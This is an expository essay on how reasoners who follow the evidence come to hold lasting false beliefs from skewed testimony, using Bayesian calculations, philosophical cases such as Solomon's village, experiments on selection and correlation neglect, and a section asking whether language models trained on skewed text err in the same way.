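# How evidence-responsive reasoners come to hold lasting false beliefs from skewed testimony, and whether language models err in the same way

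## A false belief held by someone who follows the evidence

People get much of what they believe about history, medicine, distant places and one another from what others tell them. Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things through others, including when it is reasonable to trust them and what happens when that trust goes wrong. One of its harder problems concerns a person who trusts sensibly and weighs what he hears with ordinary care, but still forms a false belief, which he may keep for life, because the reports that reached him were skewed. A newer version of the problem concerns language models, the computer systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing and sometimes produce falsehoods that are common in it.

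The standard example is Solomon, a boy in a case that Nomy Arpaly first published in 2003 and retells in *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”*. He grows up in a remote farming community, where he never gets the chance to read a book by a woman or to discuss science, mathematics or philosophy with one. He comes to believe that women are worse than men at abstract thinking.

Solomon has substantial grounds for his belief. In *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, Endre Begby points out that none of the women Solomon has dealt with in his community has shown any aptitude for abstract thought, and that his peers tell him the same thing. Begby presumes that Solomon's schooling also included much of what his peers believe. The philosopher Miranda Fricker adds details about the village in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. In her description, quoted in Robert Vinten's *On Prejudice* (2025),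 the local library's books of abstract thought are all by men, and the many men Solomon has met who think abstractly seem to agree that women "are not really up to it".

### Why Arpaly and Fricker do not blame him

Arpaly calls Solomon's belief an honest mistake. By her definition, ignorance is honest if it does not result from culpable action or inaction, self-deception, or other motivated irrationality. The test is whether the person would have avoided or lost the belief if he had cared about the right things. She contrasts Solomon with a man who cites the lack of studies as his reason for not believing that catcalls upset women. That man sees the evidence every day, and a little concern for women would have made him notice it. Solomon could care about women as much as anyone and still find very little evidence against his belief in his village.

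Arpaly thinks many beliefs from the past were of this kind. Her extreme example is the belief that masturbation is wrong, which Immanuel Kant shared and which led to cruelty to children. Most people had no obvious motive for believing it. In her view, they believed it because others taught it to them and they never met anyone who doubted it, and people of average rationality hold a great many of their factual beliefs for the same reason.

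In the passage that Vinten quotes, Fricker says that Solomon "could not be accused of any marked irrationality". This is more useful here than Arpaly's claim that his mistake is honest, because an honest mistake can come from bad reasoning. Arpaly counts a person who commits the gambler's fallacy without ever having heard of it as honestly wrong. If Fricker is right, Solomon made no such error, and his false belief comes from where he lives. *Fault and No-fault Responsibility for Implicit Prejudice* (Fricker, 2016) calls ignorance "structural" when historical and cultural circumstances cause it and personal failure does not. Fricker introduces the term in a discussion of biases that people cannot detect in themselves, but it also fits Solomon's village.

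The belief is still false. In *Prejudiced Belief*, Begby compares prejudiced beliefs with past scientific theories, most of which turned out to be false, and points out that the scientists of the time may still have had good evidence for them. The agreement about Solomon is also limited. Arpaly and Fricker are no longer lenient if he moves to a university, meets women who excel at abstract thought and does not change his mind. Begby disagrees with them about this, and philosophers who tie justification closely to truth would not call even the belief he held in his village justified.

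Solomon is fictional, and his isolation is extreme. Begby's 2021 book on prejudice, which Robin McKenna reviews in *Prejudice*, has a less extreme case. Jonny sees that most of the students in his maths class are boys, and teachers and other authority figures frequently tell him that boys are better at maths. Unlike Solomon, he isn't isolated. McKenna cautions that Begby aims to show that such a belief would be justified under some conditions and that people sometimes meet those conditions, which leaves open how many real prejudiced people resemble Solomon or Jonny.

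### Testimony and the arithmetic of belief

Philosophers call what Solomon hears testimony, a term they don't limit to courts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* defines it as any case of one person telling something to someone else, which can happen through a schoolbook as well as in conversation with a neighbour.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people believe testimony because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid replied that children trust others long before they have any such record to go on, so trust must be part of human nature, and experience only limits it. Solomon's trust is reasonable on either account. As a child he believed the adults, as Reid says children do. As he grew up he could check what they said about when to sow and which roads flood, and we can suppose they were mostly right. Hume's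 kind of inference is weak here, because the neighbours' good record on sowing is no reason to trust them on a question they are no better placed to answer than Solomon is. But he has no easy way of finding out which questions those are.

Solomon is an evidence-responsive reasoner, meaning that his confidence rises and falls with the evidence he actually receives. The usual model of such a person is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence *E* should move someone's confidence in a claim *H*. In its odds form it reads:

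$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds he gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds he should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

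Suppose Solomon starts at odds of 1 to 1 that women are worse than men at abstract thought. A neighbour tells him that they are. Solomon reckons a neighbour is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, so his odds go to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Four more neighbours tell him the same. If he treats the five remarks as independent, he multiplies by 3 five times and arrives at 243 to 1, or 99.6%.

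The multiplication is correct, but the ratio of 3 is wrong. If village custom leads people to make the remark whether or not it is true, the remark is equally probable either way. The correct ratio is then 1, and five remarks, or fifty, should not change his belief. Bayes' rule cannot correct this error, because it takes the ratio as an input. To estimate the ratio properly, he would have to know how his neighbours talk in a world where women are just as capable as men, and he doesn't realise that he lives in one.

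### Four kinds of skew

A skewed testimony environment is one where the reports that reach a person are an unrepresentative selection of what is true or of what others would say. An environment can be skewed in several ways, and each affects Solomon's calculation differently.

The simplest case is a false report. Arpaly describes a mother who discourages her daughter from abstract subjects because a reputable physician has told her that studying them could irreparably damage the girl's reproductive organs. Physicians did once teach this. The physician may be sincere, but the mother overestimates his reliability on this subject and lacks the medical training to correct her mistake. Begby holds that testimony is evidence even when it is false, and that a hearer has to adjust her beliefs to it unless she can answer it with contrary evidence or discredit its source.

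True reports can also mislead if people pass on one kind of outcome more often than another. Catharine Saint-Croix, in *Evidence in a Non-Ideal World*, compares early press portraits of two American gunmen. Micah Johnson, who was black, shot police officers in Dallas; James Holmes, who is white, murdered twelve people in a cinema in Colorado. Both had stockpiles at home. The article on Johnson mentioned his bomb-making materials, while the first description of Holmes left out his several thousand rounds of ammunition and portrayed him as a brilliant student. Two articles prove little about the press in general, but Saint-Croix also cites a comparison by Dixon and Linz of Los Angeles police data with media portrayals from the same period. The media over-represented black and Hispanic people as perpetrators and somewhat under-represented white people. A viewer who wants the right likelihood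 ratio has to estimate how likely this crime was to reach the news, which is much harder than judging whether it took place.

Repeated testimony misleads people when they wrongly assume that the reports are independent. If four of Solomon's five neighbours got their opinion from the fifth, he has heard only one independent report, and his odds should be 3 to 1 instead of 243 to 1. The consensus among the men in Fricker's version of the story may also be no stronger evidence than a single report, if they all read the same few books in the same library.

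Solomon also lacks evidence from people who never speak or whom he never meets. If a woman who did mathematics told him about it, her testimony would have a likelihood ratio below 1 and lower his confidence in his belief, but he never hears such testimony. Saint-Croix quotes another case from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. Radha lives in rural India, and her husband regularly beats her. She believes that she deserves it. Her parents, elders and friends agree that the fault must be hers, and nobody she knows has ever offered a contrary opinion. It is very hard for Radha to tell whether everyone in her community agrees or whether those who disagree keep quiet or live elsewhere.

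### Social distortion

Saint-Croix calls society's effect on the evidence in such places "social distortion". It is present for a given proposition to the extent that social factors, such as ideology or institutional policy, influence how common different evidence is in a way that pushes people towards a particular attitude to that proposition. Distortion therefore comes in degrees, and a place can have it on one question but not another. The resulting belief can still be true. Schools that teach evolution without giving equal time to intelligent design distort the evidence in this sense, and Saint-Croix thinks this benefits children. She calls the harmful case "evidential oppression", in which the available evidence about a social group disproportionately reflects an ideology that oppresses it.

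Evidential oppression requires neither fabrication, as the case of the two gunmen shows, nor malice. To Saint-Croix, film-makers who leave women out of their stories, or show them only as objects of sexual interest, seem oblivious rather than malicious, but their films still add to the evidence that women's lives are less interesting. Some distortion is surely deliberate, and she finds it hard to read innocently the Trump administration's 2017 promise of a weekly list of crimes by illegal immigrants. Every entry in such a list could be accurate, and the list could still mislead a reader who gets no matching list for citizens. On her account, the harm comes from the portrayals being systematic, whatever the intentions behind any one of them.

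She calls the result a "skeptical pothole". Philosophers have long imagined scenarios in which all of a person's evidence about the world misleads him, such as a brain kept in a vat and fed false experiences. A skeptical pothole is the same predicament confined to one topic. Solomon is right about the weather, the crops and the road to market, and he formed those beliefs by the same methods that misled him about women. His error is so hard for him to notice largely because his methods work wherever he can check them.

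It also explains why the error persists when Solomon gathers more evidence of the same kind. Random errors tend to cancel as evidence accumulates, so a person who is wrong by bad luck can usually correct the mistake by asking more people. But Solomon becomes surer of his false belief as he asks more neighbours. A sixth raises his odds from 243:1 to 729:1.

Sometimes it survives contrary evidence too. Go back to the five neighbours, and let a traveller, whom Solomon trusts exactly as much as any of them, tell him that women are every bit as capable. The likelihood ratio is now one third, and his odds fall from 243 to 1 to 81 to 1. He has listened to the traveller and lowered his confidence by just the amount that the rule requires, and he is still almost 99% sure. It would take five such travellers to bring him back to an open mind. (This supposes that he takes each traveller at face value.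 Begby argues that a belief already in place also affects, quite reasonably, how a person interprets what he meets next, which would make the road back longer.)

### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, which its developers set by training it to predict text. They first assemble a corpus of web pages, books, articles and computer code, which runs to trillions of words for the largest models. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole corpus. (It usually minimises the average of −log *p*, where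 *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.) If nine in ten writers finish a sentence the same way, the model scores best by giving that ending a probability of about 0.9, whether or not those writers are right. Developers then use post-training to shape how the model answers people. They train it on examples of good answers, reward answers that human raters or other models prefer, and, for mathematics and programming, reward answers that pass an automatic check.

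A language model seems to closely resemble Solomon. Nearly everything it can draw on about wars, vaccines or the abilities of women began as somebody's testimony, and its predictions shift with the testimony it gets. The corpus can also have every kind of skew found in the village. It includes false statements, over-represents whatever people like to write about, repeats some passages many times, and has little or nothing from people who never wrote or whose writing nobody put online. If the resemblance is real, some of a model's falsehoods are to be expected from a system that follows its evidence, and their cause should be sought in the corpus. However, there are three reasons to doubt the resemblance. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a writer will put next, and it is not obvious that doing this well requires any view on whether the writer is right. A large corpus also contains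 far more than Solomon's village did, including plenty of books by women and, for many popular falsehoods, the refutation. And post-training changes the model's answers after it has been trained on most of its text, a step with no obvious counterpart in Solomon's upbringing.

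## How selected true reports lead to a false conclusion

Solomon's neighbours told him something false, but he could have ended up just as wrong if they had given him only true reports and left others out. How far selective reporting misleads a listener depends on how much more often people pass on one kind of outcome than the other.

### Rainmaking with missing failures

Suppose the villages of a dry region hold rainmaking rituals, and rain follows a ritual with probability *q*. News of a success reaches a listener in a distant village with probability *s*, and news of a failure reaches him with probability *f*. The share of successes among the reports he hears is

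$$r=\frac{qs}{qs+(1-q)f}$$

Let *q* be 0.3, *s* 0.9 and *f* 0.2. Rain follows 30 rituals out of 100, and he hears about 27 of those. The other 70 fail, and he hears about 14. So 27 of his 41 reports, or about 66%, describe successes, and every report is true. (Whether the rituals cause any of the rain is a separate matter. It may well rain that often anyway.)

Now suppose he has heard twenty reports, thirteen of them successes, and wants to know whether the ritual works 66% of the time or 30%. If he takes the reports for a fair sample, each success has a likelihood ratio of 0.66/0.30 and each failure one of 0.34/0.70. Together they give

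$$\left(\frac{0.66}{0.30}\right)^{13}\times\left(\frac{0.34}{0.70}\right)^{7}\approx 180$$

The reports favour the wrong answer by about 180 to 1. If he had started out thinking both answers equally likely, he would now be more than 99% sure of the wrong one.

A listener who knew how news travels in the region would draw the opposite conclusion from the same twenty reports. He would expect 66% of them to be successes if the ritual works 30% of the time, and about 90% if it works 66% of the time. For him, thirteen out of twenty favours the 30% answer by about 80 to 1. He doesn't even need to know *s* and *f* separately, because the formula rearranges to

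$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{f}{s}$$

In the long run he hears 27 successes for every 14 failures. Multiplying 27/14 by *f*/*s*, which is 2/9, gives odds of 3 to 7, or a probability of exactly 30%.

He can't work out *f*/*s* from the reports alone, though. A stream with 66% successes could come from a ritual that works 66% of the time, if successes and failures are equally likely to reach him. It could also come from a ritual that works 30% of the time, if failures are two-ninths as likely as successes to reach him, or 10% of the time, if they are about a seventeenth as likely. All three cases would produce the same reports with the same probabilities, so he couldn't tell them apart however many reports he heard. He would have to get the ratio some other way, perhaps by attending every ritual in one village for a few years and comparing his count with what people elsewhere had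 heard.

### Why more reports do not help

A listener who takes the reports for a fair sample is a misspecified learner, meaning that his assumptions about how his data arise exclude the way they really arise. The statistician Robert Berk studied what happens to such a learner in the long run. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the learner's belief ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which need not include the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to much larger families of hypotheses. In their version, belief gathers around whichever hypotheses have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real source of the data. This is a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts the data.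 For a hypothesis that a share *θ* of reports will be successes, when the real share is *r*, it is

$$D(r\,\|\,\theta)=r\log\frac{r}{\theta}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-\theta}$$

It equals zero when *θ* = *r* and grows as the two move apart. The listener treats *θ* as the rate at which the ritual works. Provided he has not ruled out values near *r* in advance, then after *n* reports $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and for any small margin *ε*,

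$$P\left(|\theta-r|<\varepsilon \mid x_1,\dots,x_n\right)\to 1 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

So he becomes certain of 66% and rules out the true figure of 30%. With forty reports in the same proportion as his first twenty, the odds would already rise from 180 to 1 to more than 32,000 to 1. He also gets no warning, because the reports keep arriving at the rate he expects.

If he were sure from the start that no ritual works more than half the time, he would settle on 50%, the closest rate to 66% that he considers possible. Berk also found that belief may never settle. This would happen to a listener who considers only 25% and 75% possible and hears of successes half the time. Each success triples his odds on 75% and each failure cuts them to a third, so the odds drift up and down forever.

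### Why people trust diviners

Real villagers also try rituals themselves and watch their neighbours use them. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, Hong and Henrich (2021) built a model with all three kinds of evidence to explain why divination, the use of supernatural means to find out hidden things, persists. They argue that people consult diviners mainly because they want accurate information. Ancient Greek generals, for instance, repeated a divination before important decisions. If they only wanted to raise morale, they would have had little reason to repeat it once they had the answer they liked.

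Their fieldwork among the Yi of Sichuan, in south-west China, supports this. A Yi diviner reads the bubbles around an egg yolk in water to learn which animal a sick client should sacrifice. A doubtful client can have a second diviner check the answer by burning a sheep's shoulder blade and reading the cracks. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client repeats the whole procedure until he gets a favourable sign. He is plainly trying to check the answer, but the check will always succeed because he repeats it until it does. When the researchers asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works, the average answer was 64%, and only 9% said never.

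In the model, each person's belief is a beta distribution over possible success rates, with mean *α*/(*α* + *β*), where *α* counts evidence that the practice works and *β* counts evidence that it doesn't. People in each generation start from a prior, learn from the reports and actions of some members of the previous generation, and then add their own experience. They use the practice if its expected benefit exceeds its cost, without asking whether it does better than chance. Hong and Henrich find this assumption reasonable because many problems go away by themselves. The practice's true success rate is 10%.

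When everyone reported all failures, beliefs ended up much closer to 10% than when 30% or 60% of failures went unreported. By the formula for the rainmakers, losing those failures would raise the share of successes among reports to only 14% and 22%. People would have to be sixteen times as likely to pass on a success as a failure for reporting alone to make a practice that works 10% of the time look like one that works 64% of the time. So under-reporting probably doesn't fully explain what the Yi said. A sick person's sacrifice will also often seem to have worked because many illnesses clear up without treatment.

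Strong priors had a large effect even with complete reporting. When Hong and Henrich gave people priors equivalent to 1, 10 or 20 successes, the average belief settled at 11%, 22% and 34% respectively. Each generation started again from the same prior, so the evidence never overwhelmed it.

People also misread what others do. If a cure is worth ten times its cost, it makes sense to try it if one thinks it works more than 10% of the time. An onlooker can't tell whether a client is 15% or 90% confident. When the benefit was five, ten and twenty times the cost, average beliefs were about 9%, 15% and 14% respectively, so this effect alone was small in those runs. It grew when people gave more weight to what others did, and then even initial sceptics could come to overestimate the practice.

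Hong and Henrich think Chinese historical texts probably leave out many failed predictions and failed attempts to make rain. Diviners have a reason to advertise their successes, and where everyone relies on divination, a person who mentions failures may seem to be breaking a norm. Under-reporting is therefore plausible, but the texts don't show how many failures their writers left out.

People do see some rituals fail, and one might expect those failures to be enough to destroy the belief. Hong (2025), in *When Rituals Fail*, explains why they usually aren't. Rain should follow if the ritual works (*h*) and if this performance of it met all the conditions (*a*): the specialist made no mistake, nobody had broken a taboo, and so on. If no rain comes (*d*), at least one of the two is false. Hong uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for how far the main belief should fall:

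$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{1-P(a\mid h)}{1-P(a\mid h)\,P(h)}\;P(h)$$

Suppose a villager is 95% sure that the ritual works, but thinks that only three performances in ten meet all the conditions. One failure lowers his confidence to 93%. Such small drops add up, though a single one can look like stubbornness. If he learned of ten failures, each with its own possible excuse, his confidence would fall to about 35%. If he learned of only two of them, he would still be about 90% sure.

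Hong argues that rituals survive because doubt seldom accumulates in this way. People forget or play down failures and keep no written record of them, and those who privately doubt a ritual take their neighbours' participation as a sign of belief. Belief sometimes collapses when a failure is too public to hide, as when many Millerites, members of a nineteenth-century American religious movement, left after the world did not end on the date they had calculated. Hong's paper proposes experiments on how much a failed ritual lowers confidence but doesn't report any.

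### A propagandist who shares only real studies

Scientists use controlled trials and reviews of all the studies on a question to count failures alongside successes. But people who depend on others to tell them about the studies are in much the same position as the distant listener. American tobacco companies took advantage of this in 1954, when the research committee they had set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking and questioned the rest.

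*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates the strategy. Scientists in the model choose between treatment A, which everyone knows succeeds half the time, and a newer treatment B, which is slightly better, though the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist runs *n* trials of the treatment he currently thinks is better, shares the results with his contacts, and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers do no research, start out sceptical of B, and learn from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on only those in which B did badly. He invents no results and does not communicate with the scientists.

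Weatherall and colleagues varied the number of scientists from 4 to 50, the trials per study from 1 to 1,000, and B's success rate from 51% to 70%. They ran each setting 1,000 times and left out the runs in which the scientists reached the wrong conclusion, which were never more than 10% of runs. In a wide range of the remaining cases, the scientists became more than 99% sure that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse.

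Suppose B succeeds 55% of the time, and twenty scientists each test it ten times per round. A study with *x* successes multiplies the odds that B is better by (0.55/0.45) raised to the power 2*x* − 10. The average study has 5.5 successes, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.22, which we can call one step up. By chance, about 26% of the studies have fewer than five successes, and together these lower the odds by about sixteen steps per round. A policy maker who listens to ten of the scientists gets ten steps up from them and sixteen steps down from the propagandist, so on average each round takes him further from the truth. He would need to listen to sixteen of the twenty to make any progress.

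Some of the propagandist's power here comes from sending policy makers studies they have already seen, which they count again. If they recognised the repeats, listening to nine scientists would be enough in this example. Weatherall and colleagues also ran simulations without this double counting and found that the propagandist was weaker, especially against policy makers with many scientific contacts, but that the overall pattern was similar.

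Policy makers are easiest to mislead when the difference between the treatments is small and the studies are small, because chance then produces many misleading results. If B works 55% of the time, about 13% of studies with 100 trials would favour A, compared with fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 trials. Adding scientists does not necessarily help, because if each policy maker can follow only a few of them, a larger community mostly gives the propagandist more results to choose from. A long scientific debate also helps him when he is winning, because it gives him more rounds in which to share misleading results.

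A company can also run its own studies and publish only those that suit it. Weatherall and colleagues found that it should divide its budget into the smallest studies possible. With a thousand single-trial studies of B, it could publish only the 450 or so failures, and B would seem never to work. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who, to be fair, reports one study on each side every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than with a journalist who picked two studies at random.

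The people in these simulations take each result at face value. A policy maker who knew that the propagandist passes on every bad result could learn from how few there are. If B were really worse, succeeding 45% of the time, about half the studies would have fewer than five successes. Receiving only five such studies from twenty scientists would therefore favour B, by about 15 to 1. The model is offered as support for the historical case made by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who documented the tobacco industry's strategy from records released in lawsuits, and not as proof of what happened.

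### Crime in the news

Crime reporting can mislead in the same way without anyone planning it. Suppose one group commits 30% of a city's crimes, and editors are twice as likely to report a crime if a member of that group committed it. The group would then make up about 46% of the perpetrators in the news. The Los Angeles comparison that Saint-Croix cites found a distortion of this kind.

Saint-Croix also cites research on how the media portray suspects. Entman and Rojecki examined crime coverage in Chicago in 1990–91 and 1993–94 and found that it named white suspects far more often than black suspects, and a name makes a suspect seem more human. Chiricos and Eschholz found that black suspects appeared in police mugshots significantly more often than white suspects. A viewer who knew exactly how much more often crimes by one group make the news could correct his estimate of who commits them.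 But he could not use that ratio to work out how much the mugshots had affected his idea of what people in that group are like.

All three studies examine coverage. They don't measure what viewers came to believe, or whether any of them allowed for the selection.

### Whether people correct for what is missing

Economists use the term "selection neglect" for the failure to make that allowance. *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) links it to overoptimism in people who learn from others. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested for it in a Bonn laboratory, using a task where participants knew exactly how the selection worked.

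A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average, earning more the closer they came. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to reach three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. Anyone who had guessed "above" could work out that each hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, and so 70 on average. A control group of 38 people saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number, so they had the same information without having to infer it.

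In one task, participants first saw 150 and then 110, 150 and 110. Those four numbers average 130. The two hidden numbers count as 70 each, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. The median answer was 110 in the control group and 120 among the 74 people who had to work out the hidden numbers. Across all eight tasks, Enke measured neglect of the hidden numbers on a scale from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for averaging only the visible numbers. Having to infer the hidden numbers raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6.

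That average combines very different responses. When Enke classified participants by the rule that best fitted their answers, 60% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them entirely. Another group first did six practice tasks and learned the true answer after each one, but the practice did not reduce neglect.

Further experiments suggest that many participants never thought about the hidden numbers. For some people, the computer picked which four of the eight numbers to show at random, so there was no selection to correct for, and many of them still just averaged what they saw. People neglected the hidden numbers more when the arithmetic was harder, even though those numbers were no harder to infer. A short on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut this neglect by about half.

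Unlike the distant listener, these participants had everything they needed to make the correction, so those who averaged the visible numbers made a mistake in reasoning. A reminder that some failures never reach him would help the listener less, because he could still have no idea how many there are.

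## Repeated reports, silence and missing speakers

A listener can also misjudge how many people independently hold an opinion he hears. Five neighbours may all be repeating one man's opinion, while several others disagree and keep quiet.

### One opinion from five neighbours

Solomon's odds should be 3 to 1 if his five neighbours are all repeating one opinion, and 243 to 1 if each has judged for himself. Many real cases probably fall somewhere in between, because people partly copy and partly judge for themselves. Suppose the first neighbour judges for himself and is right 75% of the time, which gives the ratio of 3. Each of the other four repeats the first neighbour's opinion with probability *c*, and otherwise judges for himself with the same accuracy. When one of them agrees with the first, the likelihood ratio of his remark is

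$$\frac{c+0.75(1-c)}{c+0.25(1-c)}$$

If *c* is 0.5, this comes to 1.4, and five neighbours who agree should bring Solomon to about 11.5 to 1, compared with 4.7 to 1 if *c* is 0.8.

A neighbour who contradicts the first, however, can't have copied him, so his opinion keeps its full likelihood ratio of one third no matter how common copying is. With *c* at 0.8, a single dissenter should lower Solomon's odds from 4.7 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. If he instead gives every opinion equal weight, he remains almost certain, as he did after hearing the traveller.

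To get this right, Solomon would need some idea of who has been talking to whom. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, gave people that knowledge and found that many still double-counted repeated information. Participants in Bonn had to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, each of which averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer. Participants had to answer questions about this setup correctly before they could start. The second group could work out the missing estimates by doubling each intermediary's report and subtracting A's estimate, so both groups had the same information.

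In one task the true number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best answer is their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average about 9.9 because computer A's estimate of 12 is included in all of them. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of the ten tasks the two groups differed significantly in the direction expected from double counting.

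Enke and Zimmermann describe a participant's answer as

$$b=\bar{s}+\tfrac{3}{8}\,\chi\,(s_A-\bar{s}_{BCD})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of all four estimates, $s_A$ is A's estimate and $\bar{s}_{BCD}$ is the average of the other three. Someone with *χ* = 0 corrects fully for the repetition, and someone with *χ* = 1 just averages the numbers on the screen. In the appendix, Enke and Zimmermann give a median *χ* of 0.68 for the 47 people who saw the mixed reports and 0.05 for the 47 who saw the separate estimates. Most people were close to one extreme or the other. Tripling the stakes for another 94 people made them take longer, but the medians hardly changed, at 0.65 and 0.02.

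People seem to double-count mostly because they don't notice that reports repeat the same information. With only two computers and one intermediary, double counting essentially disappeared, though in that version the intermediary's report was already the correct answer. When Enke and Zimmermann added two more intermediaries, who repeated the same two computers' estimates in other forms, *χ* rose by about 0.34 on average, even though the correct answer was no harder to calculate. Giving people a mixture of separate and repeated estimates, and telling them to watch for the difference, lowered *χ* by about 0.25 compared with the original task. In an experimental market where traders learned the true value after every round, those who double-counted showed little sign of learning from this feedback.

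Double-counting doesn't by itself push people towards any particular falsehood. People who double-count A's estimate err in the same direction as A, so if A is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, their mistakes cancel over many tasks. Double-counting can sustain one false belief for life only if the repeated source is wrong in the same direction every time, as it is in Solomon's village.

People can also hear their own opinions back from those they have influenced. *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) models ordinary people who, when they meet, both adopt the average of their estimates. A few "forceful" people, such as party leaders, can pull others towards their own view without changing it themselves. If a leader whose estimate is 60 met a villager whose estimate is 20 as an equal, both would move to 40. But if the leader first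 persuaded the villager to give his own estimate only a tenth of the weight, the villager would move to 56. If the leader later consulted him as an equal, they would settle on 58, because the villager's estimate would already be mostly the leader's own.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that everyone in such a society eventually agrees, as long as even forceful people sometimes listen. The agreed estimate can be furthest from the truth when several forceful people listen mainly to those they have already influenced. A well-connected society limits this error, because forceful people hear a wider range of opinions before they spread their own. The people in this model follow a rule of thumb, and a Bayesian who knew the history of their conversations would be harder to mislead.

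### How rational people copy a mistake

Even people who know exactly how copying works can all end up wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this can happen in an informational cascade, where it makes sense for each person to follow those before him regardless of his own information.

Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to plant a new seed, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. He sees what earlier farmers chose but not their test results, and he tosses a coin if he thinks the two seeds are equally good bets.

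The first farmer follows his test, so the second can work out what it showed. If the second farmer's test agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose the new seed really is better. The possible outcomes for the first two farmers are then

$$P(\text{both plant})=0.7\times(0.7+0.3\times 0.5)=0.595$$

$$P(\text{both refuse})=0.3\times(0.3+0.7\times 0.5)=0.195$$

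$$P(\text{they differ})=1-0.595-0.195=0.21$$

A third farmer has seen both of them plant, but his own test came out against the new seed. Two plantings in a row have a probability of 0.595 if the new seed is better and 0.195 if it is worse, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.05. His own test has a ratio of 3/7. The product is about 1.3, which still favours the new seed, so he plants it. He would also have planted it if his test had been favourable, so the fourth farmer learns nothing from his choice. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after him.

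The same reasoning applies in reverse if the first two farmers refuse. If they differ, their choices cancel and the third farmer is in the position of the first. The probability *w* that the farmers end up copying a mistake therefore satisfies

$$w=0.195+0.21\,w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w=\frac{0.195}{0.79}\approx 0.247$$

About one time in four, every later farmer refuses a better seed. The probability that no cascade has started after ten farmers is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%. A farmer with nobody to copy would be wrong 30% of the time, and watching a thousand neighbours only lowers that to about 25%. If 101 farmers had shared their test results, the majority of those results would have been wrong less than one time in 10,000.

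Before he looks at his own test, a farmer who understands this should be only 75% sure that the new seed is better, even if he has seen a thousand others in a row plant it. He knows that the first two in the cascade supplied all the evidence. A farmer who treats each planter as an independent test with a ratio of 7/3 would reach odds of almost 4,800 to 1 after only ten. Cascades can therefore make people copy a mistake without double counting, but people probably become certain of the mistake only if they double count.

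Because the evidence behind a cascade is so thin, a little new information can end it. If someone publicly announces that the new seed is worse, the next farmer will follow his own test again, even if everybody knows the announcer is right only 57% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated the effect of occasional public news, though in their example the news is as accurate as each person's private information. When that accuracy is 75%, the probability that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade is 81% without public news, 86% with an average of one public release per thousand people, and 98% with ten.

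They suggest that something of this kind may have happened in a village in New Mexico in the 1940s. A new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, and the share of growers who used it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it was down to 3%, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. (They had by then eaten it, of course, which is better evidence than most people in a cascade ever get.)

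This fragility makes cascades a poor explanation of Solomon's belief, or of any belief that lasts for generations. A custom that people enforce by punishing dissenters generally grows stronger as more people join it, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, but a cascade is no stronger after a million people than after three. A mistaken cascade lasts only if something keeps new information from becoming public. A farmer with a much better test could also end it, if he came late in the line and the others knew how good his test was. The women in Solomon's village are, in a sense, in that farmer's position, but nobody has asked them.

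### What people infer from silence

People often take silence as evidence. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it by now if it were true. This kind of reasoning is often justified. For example, a sports fan who worries that his team will trade its star player can take the absence of news as a sign that it hasn't done so yet.

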